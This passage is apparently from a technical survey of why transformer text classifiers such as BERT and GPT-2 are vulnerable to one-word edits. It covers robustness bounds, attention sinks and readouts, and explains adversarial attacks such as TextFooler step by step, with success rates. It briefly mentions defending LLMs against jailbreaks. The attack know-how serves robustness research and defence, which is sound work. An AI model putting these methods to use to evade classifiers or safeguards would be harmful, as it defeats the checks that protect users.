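Even this small gap is probably not caused by the mask. Castin and colleagues also reach $n+1$ in their proof for the unmasked case, so the $4n+1$ in their theorem is looser than necessary. For very long texts, they also derive a bound that doesn't depend on $n$ and is the same for both kinds of attention.

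A smaller upper bound does not show that a model is more robust, because a bound can be far above the model's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose an encoder has a true constant of 3 and a proven bound of 20, while a decoder has a true constant of 5 and a proven bound of 10. The decoder has the better guarantee, but its output can change faster.

The growth with $\sqrt n$ also needs some care, because it concerns the outputs of all $n$ tokens together. Suppose every token attends only to "Nice". If the value vector of "Nice" moves by a distance of 1, all $n$ outputs move by 1, and the length of the combined change is $\sqrt n$. A classifier that reads a single token sees a change of only 1. An intermediate step in the proof by Castin and colleagues leads to a bound for one token's output:

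$$\|\text{change in } s_r\|\;\le\;\|W_V\|\,\bigl(1+2\|A\|R^2\bigr)\,\|\text{change in the input vectors}\|$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the text or on whether there is a mask. Over several layers, length can matter, because the readout draws on other tokens whose vectors have also changed.

These bounds are far too large to guarantee anything about a full model. For BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues estimate that $R^2\gamma$ is on the order of 100 to 1,000, where $\gamma$ comes from the eigenvalues of $A$ and is at most $\|A\|$. The factor in brackets is therefore at least about 200. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so a factor of 200 per layer comes to about $4\times10^{27}$ over twelve layers. Methods that certify individual texts need finer calculations.

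However, some inputs do have large constants. If $W_V$ is the identity matrix, unmasked attention has a constant of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ at some inputs, for every text length $n$ that occurs in practice. But in a text of $n$ identical vectors, the constant is exactly 1. A bound for the whole ball has to cover the worst input, even if no real text comes close to it.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

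Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants on real text in pretrained BERT, both in its normal form and with a causal mask, and in GPT-2, both pretrained and with random weights. The texts were passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from AG News, a collection of news articles, with ten passages for each even length.

For each passage, they recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer and computed the largest factor by which the layer could stretch a tiny change to them. With 100 tokens, the layer's Jacobian has 76,800 rows and columns, so they used power iteration instead of writing it out. This method starts from a random direction and repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose until the direction converges to the one the layer stretches most.

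On real text of $n$ tokens, the constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ in normal BERT, in BERT with a causal mask and in GPT-2 with random weights. At this rate, going from 6 tokens to 96 doubles the constant.

They then constructed inputs designed to have a large constant. Each input has one vector of length $R$ and $n-1$ identical vectors, placed either at the opposite point or halfway along the first vector, depending on the eigenvalues of $A$. On these inputs the constant grew like $\sqrt n$, so it quadruples when the input grows from 6 tokens to 96. For both versions of BERT, the constructed vectors were about as long as those from real text, but for random GPT-2 they had to be much longer (100 compared with 27.7). The constructed vectors need not correspond to actual words, so an attacker who can only edit text may be unable to produce similar inputs.

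Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception, as its constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$ on real text. Castin and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's learned position encodings, which make the size of the token vectors depend on the length of the text. The bound still holds, but $R$ differs between short and long texts. The mask is an unlikely cause, since GPT-2 with random weights has the same mask and did not show this growth.

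In the experiment, the constant grows with text length at a similar rate with and without the mask. Unusually, the two versions of BERT being compared started from the same pretrained weights. But BERT learned those weights without a mask, so the masked version is not a decoder that anyone would use. The published plots show the first attention layer for normal BERT and the seventh for the masked version, so readers can compare the growth rates but not the sizes of the constants. The constant describes how one attention layer responds to tiny shifts, and Castin and colleagues did not measure whether changing a word flips a label.

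### One word in a long text

In a long enough text, a single word should matter very little, because attention averages over so many others. Hahn (2019) formalized this intuition as a lemma in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. If a transformer's weights are fixed and one token in a text of $n$ tokens is replaced, other than the one at the readout position, the final vector at the readout position changes by at most $K/n$, where $K$ depends on the model but not on $n$.

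The proof starts from a limit on the attention weights. If every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, no token can receive a weight above

$$\frac{e^{B}}{e^{B}+(n-1)e^{-B}}\;\le\;\frac{e^{2B}}{n-1}$$

In the first layer, every other token therefore receives only a share of order $1/n$ of the change. In the second layer, a token again receives a small share from the edited position, plus the average of the changes at all the other positions, which is also of order $1/n$ because each of those changes is. The same argument applies to each later layer. The proof assumes that the edit doesn't change the attention weights. If they do change, this adds further terms of order $1/n$, so the conclusion still holds.

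The lemma requires the number of layers and the weights to stay the same as the text gets longer, and the embeddings to be bounded. The feed-forward networks and any normalisation must also be Lipschitz continuous.

Hahn's version also has no causal mask, and the same proof does not apply to a decoder. The second token of a decoder divides its attention between only two tokens, so an edit to the first word can change the second token's representation by an amount that does not shrink as the text grows. In the earlier two-layer calculation, for example, the first word's weight at the last token shrinks more slowly than $1/n$.

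### Why one word can still flip the label

Hahn's lemma limits how far one token can move the output, but whether the label flips also depends on how far the output has to move. This may explain why the one-word attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded on more than 80% of test texts despite this limit.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, give an extreme example. They built an encoder that reads its label from the classification token and decides whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, a task called PARITY. The first layer uses equal attention to compute the share of ones. The second uses two heads, one favouring odd positions and the other even positions, to work out whether the count is odd. The encoder gives the right answer for strings of any length. When the number of tokens $n$ is even, its log odds are

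$$F=\pm\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and the sign is positive if the number of ones is odd. With 100 tokens and $c=1$, a string with an odd number of ones gets a probability of 0.50004. Flipping any one bit lowers the probability to 0.49996 and reverses the label. This encoder obeys Hahn's lemma at every length, and a single edit always defeats it.

Layer normalisation can then turn a tiny difference into a large one, because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries and so scales very small entries up to the standard size. Chiang and Cholak used this to make their encoder arbitrarily confident on strings of any length. The method works only when dividing by the exact standard deviation. Practical implementations add a small number $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and Hahn's lemma then applies again. Even so, with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$,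 the value in Chiang and Cholak's training experiments, a normalisation step can magnify a small change by up to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or about 316.

Attention can also concentrate on one word. The limit on the attention weights falls like $1/n$ only once the text is long compared with $e^{2B}$. The largest weight that a single token can receive is:

| Scores between | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 512 tokens |
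|---|---|---|---|
| **−1 and 1** | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| **−3 and 3** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| **−5 and 5** | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. If its attention scores can reach 5, one token can receive nearly all of a head's attention even in an input of that length.

Chiang and Cholak studied this with a second task, FIRST, in which the label is the first bit. Transformers trained on strings of length 10 did barely better than chance on strings of length 1,000, because the attention on the first bit was too diluted. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied the attention scores by $\log n$, the models learned the task perfectly. In their hand-built version with this change, the first bit receives more than half the attention at any length. A model that has to find one decisive word in a long text needs this kind of concentrated attention, which also gives an attacker a single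 word to target.

The constant $K$ is also enormous. In Hahn's proof, it is the size of the change in the embedding multiplied by $H^LC^{2L}$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $L$ is the number of layers, and $C$ is at least 4. For BERT-base, which has 12 heads and 12 layers, that factor is at least $2.5\times10^{27}$, so dividing by 512 tokens makes no practical difference. The true effect of a word is surely far smaller than this bound, but the lemma does not show how much smaller. Hahn describes the result as asymptotic and notes that a transformer may do well on short inputs.

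Attackers also often change several words. If they may replace a tenth of the text, the number of edits grows in proportion to $n$, and their effects, each of order $1/n$, can add up to a total that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

### Average sensitivity

Lipschitz constants and Hahn's lemma limit the worst case. Other theoretical work studies how much the output changes on average when a token changes at random. Most of it uses strings of zeros and ones, which are in effect texts with a two-word vocabulary.

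Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard definition from computer science. For a classifier $f$ with two labels, the sensitivity at a string $x$ is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the label. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all $2^n$ strings:

$$s(x,f)=\#\{i: f(x^{\oplus i})\ne f(x)\},\qquad \text{as}_n(f)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_x s(x,f)$$

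where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped.

Three simple functions show how little this average reveals about deliberate attacks. FIRST and PARITY are the tasks from before, and MAJORITY asks whether more than half of the bits are ones. For strings of 101 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Chance that a random flip changes the label | Strings whose label one chosen flip can change |
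|---|---|---|---|
| **FIRST** | 1 | 1% | 100% |
| **MAJORITY** | 8 | 8% | 16% |
| **PARITY** | 101 | 100% | 100% |

FIRST has the lowest average sensitivity of the three because a random flip rarely hits the first bit, but an attacker can change the label of any string by flipping that bit. MAJORITY has a higher average sensitivity but is much harder to attack with one flip, because its sensitivity is zero for 84% of strings. For the rest, which have 50 or 51 ones, 51 different flips would each change the label.

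A sentiment classifier that relies on one strong adjective resembles FIRST. Its sensitivity is low because replacing a random word in the review will usually miss the adjective, but an attacker who finds the adjective can change the prediction by replacing it.

Noise stability is a related average in which many bits can change at once. Flip each bit independently with probability $\delta$. The noise stability of $f$ is the probability that the label stays the same minus the probability that it changes. Both averages depend on how $f$ breaks down into simpler parts. Any function on bit strings is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the bits. If $d_k$ is the sum of the squared weights for subsets of $k$ bits, then

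$$\text{as}_n(f)=\sum_k k\,d_k,\qquad \text{noise stability}=\sum_k(1-2\delta)^k d_k$$

Functions that depend mainly on parities of a few bits have low average sensitivity and high noise stability. But noise stability, like average sensitivity, does not measure the effect of changes chosen by an attacker. If each of the 101 bits flips with 5% probability, the MAJORITY label changes about 14% of the time, whereas an attacker who can choose five bits to flip can change it for 68% of strings.

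### The bias towards low sensitivity

Transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers had low average sensitivity even with random weights. Their sensitivity was lower than that of recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time.

Hahn and Rofin found a similar result for trained models. They created random functions on strings of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then had each model label all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive on average than the true functions, and they were least sensitive when the models had the least training data.

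Hahn and Rofin's explanation rests on sharpness, the average squared change in a trained transformer's output when all its weights shift by a tiny amount in a random direction. They prove that for a classifier with outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about $\text{as}_n(f)/n$, less a small term that shrinks as the vectors get wider. This ratio, the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length, is 1 for PARITY at every length, so almost any such shift ruins the solution. For MAJORITY and FIRST, it tends to zero as inputs get longer. To the extent that training tends to settle on solutions that survive small shifts in the weights, it will favour functions with low average sensitivity.

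They tested the prediction by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For FIRST and MAJORITY, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

Despite this bias, the classifier can still be very sensitive on some inputs. Another of their results links the sensitivity at a string to layer normalisation, which can magnify differences when a vector's entries have little variance. For MAJORITY, the result does not require this magnification to grow on average. But at strings with almost equal numbers of zeros and ones, the combined magnification over all layers must grow roughly like $n^{1/4}$ if the model's weights stay bounded. A transformer can therefore have low sensitivity on most strings and high sensitivity near the boundary between the two labels. An attack that looks for the most damaging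 word at each step moves a text towards that boundary, which random edits seldom reach.

These results do not show whether encoders and decoders differ. Hahn and Rofin state their results for encoders and leave open whether a causal mask leads to different limits. Their sharpness experiments on these four- to thirty-bit strings also used only encoders.

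## Measurements and changes made inside trained models

The theory shows how the effect of changing a token can spread through a model, but its upper bounds on the size of that effect are very loose. Researchers have therefore measured the spread in trained models by editing single words and comparing the internal vectors before and after. In a few cases, they have also altered the attention mechanism and checked whether attacks still worked.

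### A small edit in BERT, layer by layer

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) measured how small edits change the internal vectors of a BERT classifier fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. Each edit replaced a token with the vocabulary token whose embedding points in the most similar direction. For each of 500 reviews, they found the five tokens whose replacement moved the embeddings least, then measured the distance between the original and edited reviews' vectors at each of the 12 layers.

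The average distance grew with depth until the last layer, where it fell. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning. In their view, the earlier layers keep general-purpose representations, while the last layer adapts to the task and behaves more like a classifier. This is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the measurement on BERT before fine-tuning. A simpler explanation is that the last layer may produce shorter vectors, since each layer's normalisation has its own learned scale. Shorter vectors would reduce the distance even if the relative change stayed the same.

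The edits were deliberately mild. The tokens that moved the embeddings least were mostly punctuation marks and numbers, which an attacker would rarely target. Replacing rarer words caused larger shifts. The distance was measured over the whole review, but the classifier reads only the classification token, so the growth in distance through the layers does not show that this token's representation moved by a similar amount.

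An edited word's own vector can behave differently from the total across all tokens. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers with the same architecture, data and initial weights on different objectives, then estimated how much information each token's vector retained about that token. This information declined steadily with depth in the next-word model, but in the masked-word model it recovered in the top two layers after an initial decline.

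Masked-word training also replaces some tokens with random ones and requires the model to restore the originals. Voita and colleagues found that, at these positions, deeper layers held less information about the random token and more about the original. The encoder had learned to use context to overwrite a word that did not belong. This could give encoders some protection against nonsensical edits, though an attacker could avoid much of it by choosing words that suit the context. The experiment did not test whether the effect protects a classifier's predictions, because the models had no classification head. The two models also differed in both attention mask and training objective, so the results cannot show which difference mattered.

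### When a moved vector moves the label

A hidden vector can move a long way without changing the label. Suppose the readout has only two numbers, $(2, 5)$, and the classification head uses the first as the log odds $F$. Changing the readout to $(2, -20)$ moves it by 25 but leaves $F$ at 2, while changing it to $(-1, 5)$ moves it by only 3 and flips the label. A readout with 768 numbers can move in many more directions without affecting $F$.

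Measurements on decoders confirm that effects inside a model can differ from effects on its output. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of edits on four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, and compared the generated text, the next-word loss and, in GPT-2, the hidden vectors. Randomly replacing 30% of the tokens or 30% of the words in GPT-2's input changed the generated text by about the same amount (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the loss rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with token replacement and to 7.4 with word replacement. They conclude that no single measure of outputs or representations reliably measures robustness.

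Chan and colleagues also used gradients to choose damaging replacement tokens and compared them with random tokens at the same positions. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models, and in GPT-2 they also disrupted the hidden vectors more. An attacker's edit would therefore probably spread further than the nearest-neighbour edits in the BERT study did.

### Attention sinks

In many trained transformers, a few tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, receive much of the attention. Softmax forces each token's attention weights to add up to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to contribute. A head can work around this by putting most of the weight on a token with a small value vector. The head's output is then close to zero, and the residual connection carries the attending token's vector forward almost unchanged.

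A sink also reduces the effect of changes to other words on a head's output. Suppose a head attends equally to ten words. If the value of one word changes by 1, the head's output changes by 0.1. If a sink takes 90% of the weight and the ten words share the rest equally, the output changes by only 0.01. In the path-sum bound, the sink shifts weight away from routes that begin at editable words.

Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks prevent tokens from mixing too much. They tested this in Gemma 7B, a Google decoder that normally begins every text with a fixed start marker. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread further without the marker than with it, which is consistent with their explanation.

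However, the test used a single prompt and measured vectors, not labels. Removing the marker may also have done more than remove the sink. In separate training experiments, a model trained with the marker always in first place lost its sink when the marker was absent, and its predictions could get much worse. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could therefore come from running the model on input it was never trained to handle.

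### The same role in BERT

BERT's input begins with a classification token instead of a start marker, and has a separator token (SEP) after each segment of text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator. The inputs it examined were mostly 128 tokens long with two separators, so the separators would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly across all tokens.

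Two findings suggest that much of BERT's attention to special tokens has little effect. Gradients reported in *What Does BERT Look At?* indicate that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator token barely changes BERT's output. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that special tokens become less prominent when researchers multiply each attention weight by the vector it applies to and measure the length of the result.

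The pattern also survives fine-tuning, at least partly. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) found that the three most-attended tokens receive about 60% of the attention, and that after fine-tuning the middle layers still favour sink tokens, including separators, full stops and tokens at the start of the text. But *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found that the classification token and separator received very little attention when the input was source code, so an account of BERT's robustness based on sinks may not apply to every task.

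Sinks in encoders and decoders also differ in whether edits to the text can affect them. A decoder's start marker can attend only to itself, so editing the text cannot change its vector. In BERT, the separator attends to the whole text, so an edit to any word can change its vector. The separator can pass that change to every token that attends to it, unless its value vector stays small. An encoder's sink might therefore offer weaker protection than a decoder's, but attention maps cannot show whether it does.

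No published test appears to have compared how an encoder responds to a changed input word with and without its attention sink. A test could run BERT normally and with attention to the separator blocked, make the same word edit in both inputs, and compare the readout and the log odds. To avoid the problem with the Gemma test, it would also need a version of BERT fine-tuned without the separator and with similar accuracy on unedited text.

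### What the classification token gathers

*A Primer in BERTology* describes an experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs in which heads in the early layers attended more to the classification token, those in the middle layers to the separator, and those in the final layers to full stops and commas. These results show where the other tokens draw information from, but the classifier's information about the text depends on what the classification token itself attends to.

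*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used a gradient-based measure to estimate how much each input token contributes to a later vector. When the input consisted of two sentences, the classification token took most of its context from the words around the separator between them, and the two tokens directly before and after the separator contributed most. The paper links this to BERT's next-sentence prediction task. The pattern may not carry over to a single film review, which has no such boundary, or to RoBERTa, which was trained without that task.

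*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in the last layer of fine-tuned BERT, the classification token attends most to the separator on most tasks and to punctuation on the other three. This leaves relatively little attention for the words themselves, so information from the words must reach the classification token largely in earlier layers, or indirectly through the separator and punctuation, whose vectors have already absorbed some of it. An attacker's edit can affect the classification token through the same indirect routes, so a small last-layer attention weight between that token and the edited word does not guarantee that the edit is harmless.

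Fine-tuning changes these patterns in ways that depend on the task. *A Primer in BERTology* reports that both special tokens receive a lot of attention after fine-tuning, and that researchers do not yet understand their functions well. The studies discussed here all used unedited text. To trace an attack, one would need to repeat the gradient measurement on the original and edited versions of the same text and find the layer where the classification token starts to differ.

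### The classification token against the mean

With the mean readout, the classifier does not depend on a single token, which might make it harder to attack. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, derived bounds on how much different readouts can respond to a small change in the input. The bound for the mean is smaller than the bound for a single token by a factor of $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The reason is a standard inequality. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in the final vector of token $j$, then

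$$\left\|\frac1n\sum_j\Delta_j\right\|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_j\|\Delta_j\|^2},\qquad \|\Delta_r\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_j\|\Delta_j\|^2}$$

where $r$ is the single token that serves as the readout.

The mean's smaller bound does not always make it change less than the single token. Suppose an edit moves all 100 token vectors by the same vector of length 1. The bounds are 1 for the mean and 10 for the single token, but both readouts move by exactly 1. If the edit instead moves only one vector by length 1, and that vector is not the single-token readout, the mean moves by 0.01 and the single token does not move.

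Ennadir and colleagues also attacked an image classifier with different readouts. The model was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Their attack shifts every pixel once, by up to 3 or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, in the direction that raises the loss. The attack success rates were:

| Images and size of shift | Classification token | Mean | Sum |
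|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 3 steps** | 18.6% | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| **CIFAR-10, 8 steps** | 29.4% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| **CIFAR-100, 3 steps** | 34.3% | 32.4% | 20.7% |
| **CIFAR-100, 8 steps** | 44.0% | 41.4% | 20.7% |

The classification token and the mean have nearly equal attack success rates, which is far from a difference of $\sqrt n$. The sum is even harder to reconcile with the bounds, because its bound is $n$ times larger than the mean's, yet its attack success rate is the lowest of the three. For a fixed number of patches, the sum is the mean multiplied by $n$, and a classification head can cancel that factor with smaller weights. A bound on the readout is therefore of little use for predicting changes in the label unless it also accounts for the head. Attack success rates against the sum also hardly change when the permitted shift almost triples, which suggests that the one-step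 attack missed adversarial examples that a stronger attack might find.

An earlier experiment on images showed a clearer advantage for averaging. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) compared models trained with and without a classification token and found that removing the token and averaging the patches greatly improved adversarial robustness. The size of the effect differed between the two experiments, and neither used discrete words.

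For text, the closest test appears to be in *Don't be a Fool* (2024), which studied offensive-language detectors and the tricks people use to evade them. It combined the classification token's vectors from several layers, for example by averaging them or adding the first layer's vector to the last. Every version uses only the classification token, so the test does not compare that token's vector with the mean of all tokens' vectors. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) also explores richer readouts for BERT, but to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

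No published study seems to have compared BERT classifiers that read out from the classification token with ones that use the mean of the token vectors, attacking both with edited text. A suitable experiment would fine-tune several copies of one pretrained encoder with each readout on the same data. It would run the same attack separately on every copy, because adversarial examples found against one readout may not work against the other. It would also record the log odds before the attack, since a more confident classifier can withstand a larger shift. Repeating the experiment on a matched decoder, with the last token and the mean as readouts, would help separate the effect of the readout from that of the attention mask.

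The readout can change the outcome of a comparison on ordinary text. On Banking, a dataset of customer questions, Ennadir and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.2% for BERT and 45.5% for GPT-2 when each model used a single-token readout. With a mean readout, BERT reached 85.1% and GPT-2 86.5%. BERT's lead of more than 30 points disappeared even though neither model's attention mask had changed. A robustness comparison that uses different readouts for the two models could be just as misleading.

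### Replacing the average inside attention

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, went further than measuring vectors. They changed how attention combines them, then attacked the resulting classifiers. Their starting point is that the attention output $s_r$ is the solution to a least-squares problem:

$$s_r=\sum_j\alpha_{rj}v_j=\arg\min_z\sum_j\alpha_{rj}\,\|v_j-z\|^2$$

Because the distances are squared, one value vector far from the others can pull the result a long way towards itself. Outliers distort averages in the same way, and statisticians often replace the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. Hou and colleagues tried several such penalties. The $\ell_1$ penalty is the unsquared distance. The Huber penalty uses the square for small distances and grows roughly linearly beyond a threshold. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) stops growing beyond a threshold $\gamma$,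 so moving a distant vector further away has no more effect.

The new layer starts from an estimate $z$, computes how far each value vector is from it, and takes a new weighted average. With MCP, the update is

$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j\alpha_{rj}w_jv_j}{\sum_j\alpha_{rj}w_j},\qquad w_j=\max\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j-z\|}-\frac1\gamma,\;0\right)$$

and the layer repeats this step about three times. Suppose four tokens receive equal attention, three have the value 1, and the attacker gives the fourth the value −7. The ordinary average is −1. With $\gamma=4$, the first three tokens are at a distance of 2 from the average and keep a positive weight, but the fourth is at a distance of 6 and gets a weight of zero. The new estimate is 1. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the outlier always keeps some weight, and three steps bring the estimate to 0.90. Softmax can never close a permitted route completely,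 but MCP can.

Hou and colleagues inserted the new layer into fine-tuned models without training them again. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under four attacks that change words or characters was:

| | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 94.2% | 19.7% | 31.7% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| **With $\ell_1$** | 94.2% | 23.8% | 43.8% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| **With Huber** | 94.2% | 24.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
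| **With MCP** | 93.2% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 51.8% | 56.2% |

MCP doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, but lowered its accuracy on unedited text by one percentage point. Three steps of the update also slightly more than doubled BERT's running time. The gains varied between models. MCP raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 13.0% to 24.4% under TextFooler, but only from 32.5% to 34.3% under TextBugger.

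This experiment gives stronger evidence about a cause than a comparison of hidden vectors, because it kept the learned weights fixed and measured the predicted label. It suggests that outlying value vectors cause some of the errors when they are included in an ordinary average. Hou and colleagues also found that attacks increase the distance between the value vectors and the average, which must be true for this explanation to hold.

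Averaging explains only part of the damage, since TextFooler lowers plain BERT's accuracy by 74.5 points and still lowers it by 54 points with MCP. Some of the remaining damage may come from edits whose value vectors stay close to the others, or from the residual connection, which carries the edited token's own vector past the new layer. An attacker who knows the threshold could also look for words that stay within it. The new layer also treats a legitimate but unusual word like an attacker's word. Many words usually indicate a news item's topic, so losing one has little effect, but a review whose verdict depends on a single adjective could suffer more.

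The weakness is not specific to bidirectional attention, since replacing the average also helped two decoders, which use a causal mask. Versions of the same layer made LLaMA more resistant to altered prompts and Vicuna more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

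## Attack experiments on BERT classifiers

Hou and colleagues tested their modified attention layer with attacks such as TextFooler, which search for damaging edits by trial and error. Most word-level attacks score how much each word affects the classifier's prediction, propose replacements for the most important words, discard replacements that fail a similarity check, and stop when the predicted label changes.

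### How TextFooler chooses its edits

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in 2019, and researchers still use it as a standard test. It is a black-box attack, and it begins by deleting each word in turn. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the correct label $y$, and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$, then the word's importance is

$$I_w=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{\setminus w})$$

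If the deletion alone flips the label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler ignores very common words such as "the" and works through the rest in order of importance.

For each word, TextFooler collects the 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps those with the right part of speech and tries each one in the sentence. Another model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, measures how similar the new sentence is to the previous version, and TextFooler drops replacements that score too low. If any remaining replacements flip the label, the attack picks the one closest in meaning to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next word.

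Take the last sentence of the café review, "Nice place to hang out & read, and free WiFi with no login procedure." All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the classifier gives the sentence a 0.96 probability of being positive. Deleting "Nice" lowers this to 0.70, deleting "free" lowers it to 0.85, and deleting any other word has almost no effect. TextFooler therefore starts with "Nice", and might proceed as follows:

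| Replacement | Similarity to previous version | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nice → Kind** | 0.79 | not tested | fails the similarity check |
| **Nice → Pleasant** | 0.97 | 0.94 | not used |
| **Nice → Decent** | 0.93 | 0.66 | kept, label still positive |
| **free → complimentary** | 0.96 | 0.58 | not used |
| **free → unpaid** | 0.90 | 0.31 | flips the label |
| **free → gratis** | 0.94 | 0.43 | flips the label, chosen |

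The result is "Decent place to hang out & read, and gratis WiFi with no login procedure." A person would still read this as praise, but "decent" is weaker than "nice", and few reviewers would write "gratis". Researchers disagree about how to count an attack's successes mainly because of small losses in meaning and naturalness like these.

### BERT's accuracy under TextFooler

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT-base on 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. These include MR, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and a fake-news dataset of full articles.

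| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MR** | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| **AG News** | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| **Yelp** | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| **IMDb** | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| **Fake news** | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

These figures correspond to attack success rates of 80 to 93%. On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

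Much of the attack's success depends on using importance scores to choose which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. This is further evidence that BERT is robust to most edits but not to well-chosen ones.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge samples of 100 adversarial texts. For the SNLI examples, which they had made to attack BERT, the label people gave the edited text matched the original's 85% of the time, and grammar ratings fell only from 4.50 to 4.27 on a five-point scale. Agreement was higher for the MR examples, at 92%, but they had made those to attack an older type of network, so the MR results are weaker evidence about attacks on BERT.

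### Other ways to find replacements

PWWS, another 2019 attack, takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of synonyms. BERT-Attack and BAE instead use a pretrained BERT model's word predictions. BAE hides a word and takes the model's predictions for the gap, while BERT-Attack leaves the word in place and takes the top predictions for that position. The predicted words fit the context but can easily differ in meaning from the original. For example, "terrible" fits before "place to hang out" as well as "nice" does.

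Hauser and colleagues ran all four attacks on BERT. The last column gives the share of swaps that their crowd workers judged to preserve the meaning of the surrounding text:

| Attack | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp | Swaps that preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TextFooler** | 85.0% | 90.5% | 24% |
| **PWWS** | 65.0% | 92.2% | 13% |
| **BERT-Attack** | 79.4% | 93.5% | 7% |
| **BAE** | 14.3% | 31.5% | 3% |

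BAE has by far the strictest sentence-similarity requirement of the four attacks, yet its word swaps got the worst ratings. A sentence encoder can give a high similarity score to two sentences that differ in one word, even if that word reverses the meaning.

Gradient-guided attacks need access to the model, but they can avoid many trial edits. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which characters to change. A2T uses gradients to rank the words, then tries replacing them with synonyms. GBDA optimises a distribution of adversarial texts rather than editing one word at a time.

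Character-level attacks such as DeepWordBug misspell important words, for example by writing "moive" for "movie". BERT's vocabulary has no entry for most misspellings, so its tokenizer splits them into fragments whose vectors are quite different from the original word's. A person can usually work out the intended word, so these edits may preserve meaning better than synonym swaps, though they are also easier to notice. In Hou and colleagues' AG News results, DeepWordBug reduced BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did.

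### Attacks and encoders since 2024

Recent attacks have not made TextFooler obsolete. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, which evolves a population of edited texts. It favours versions that bring the classifier closer to a mistake, combines their word swaps at random, and adds new ones. It chooses each new word based on up to four words on either side of the one being replaced. Because it does not replace words in a fixed order, it can find combinations of swaps that a step-by-step search would miss.

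Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and A2T on BERT:

| | MR: accuracy | MR: words changed | AG News: accuracy | AG News: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 84.2% | – | 95.1% | – |
| **A2T** | 59.8% | 12.0% | 82.9% | 7.7% |
| **BAE** | 36.5% | 13.7% | 81.6% | 7.3% |
| **GAversary** | 19.5% | 20.7% | 73.2% | 12.3% |

The accuracies imply that GAversary succeeds on 77% of MR sentences but only 23% of AG News items. In the earlier experiments, TextFooler succeeded on 87% of both. The comparison is rough because Singh and colleagues did not run TextFooler themselves and the two attacks follow different rules.

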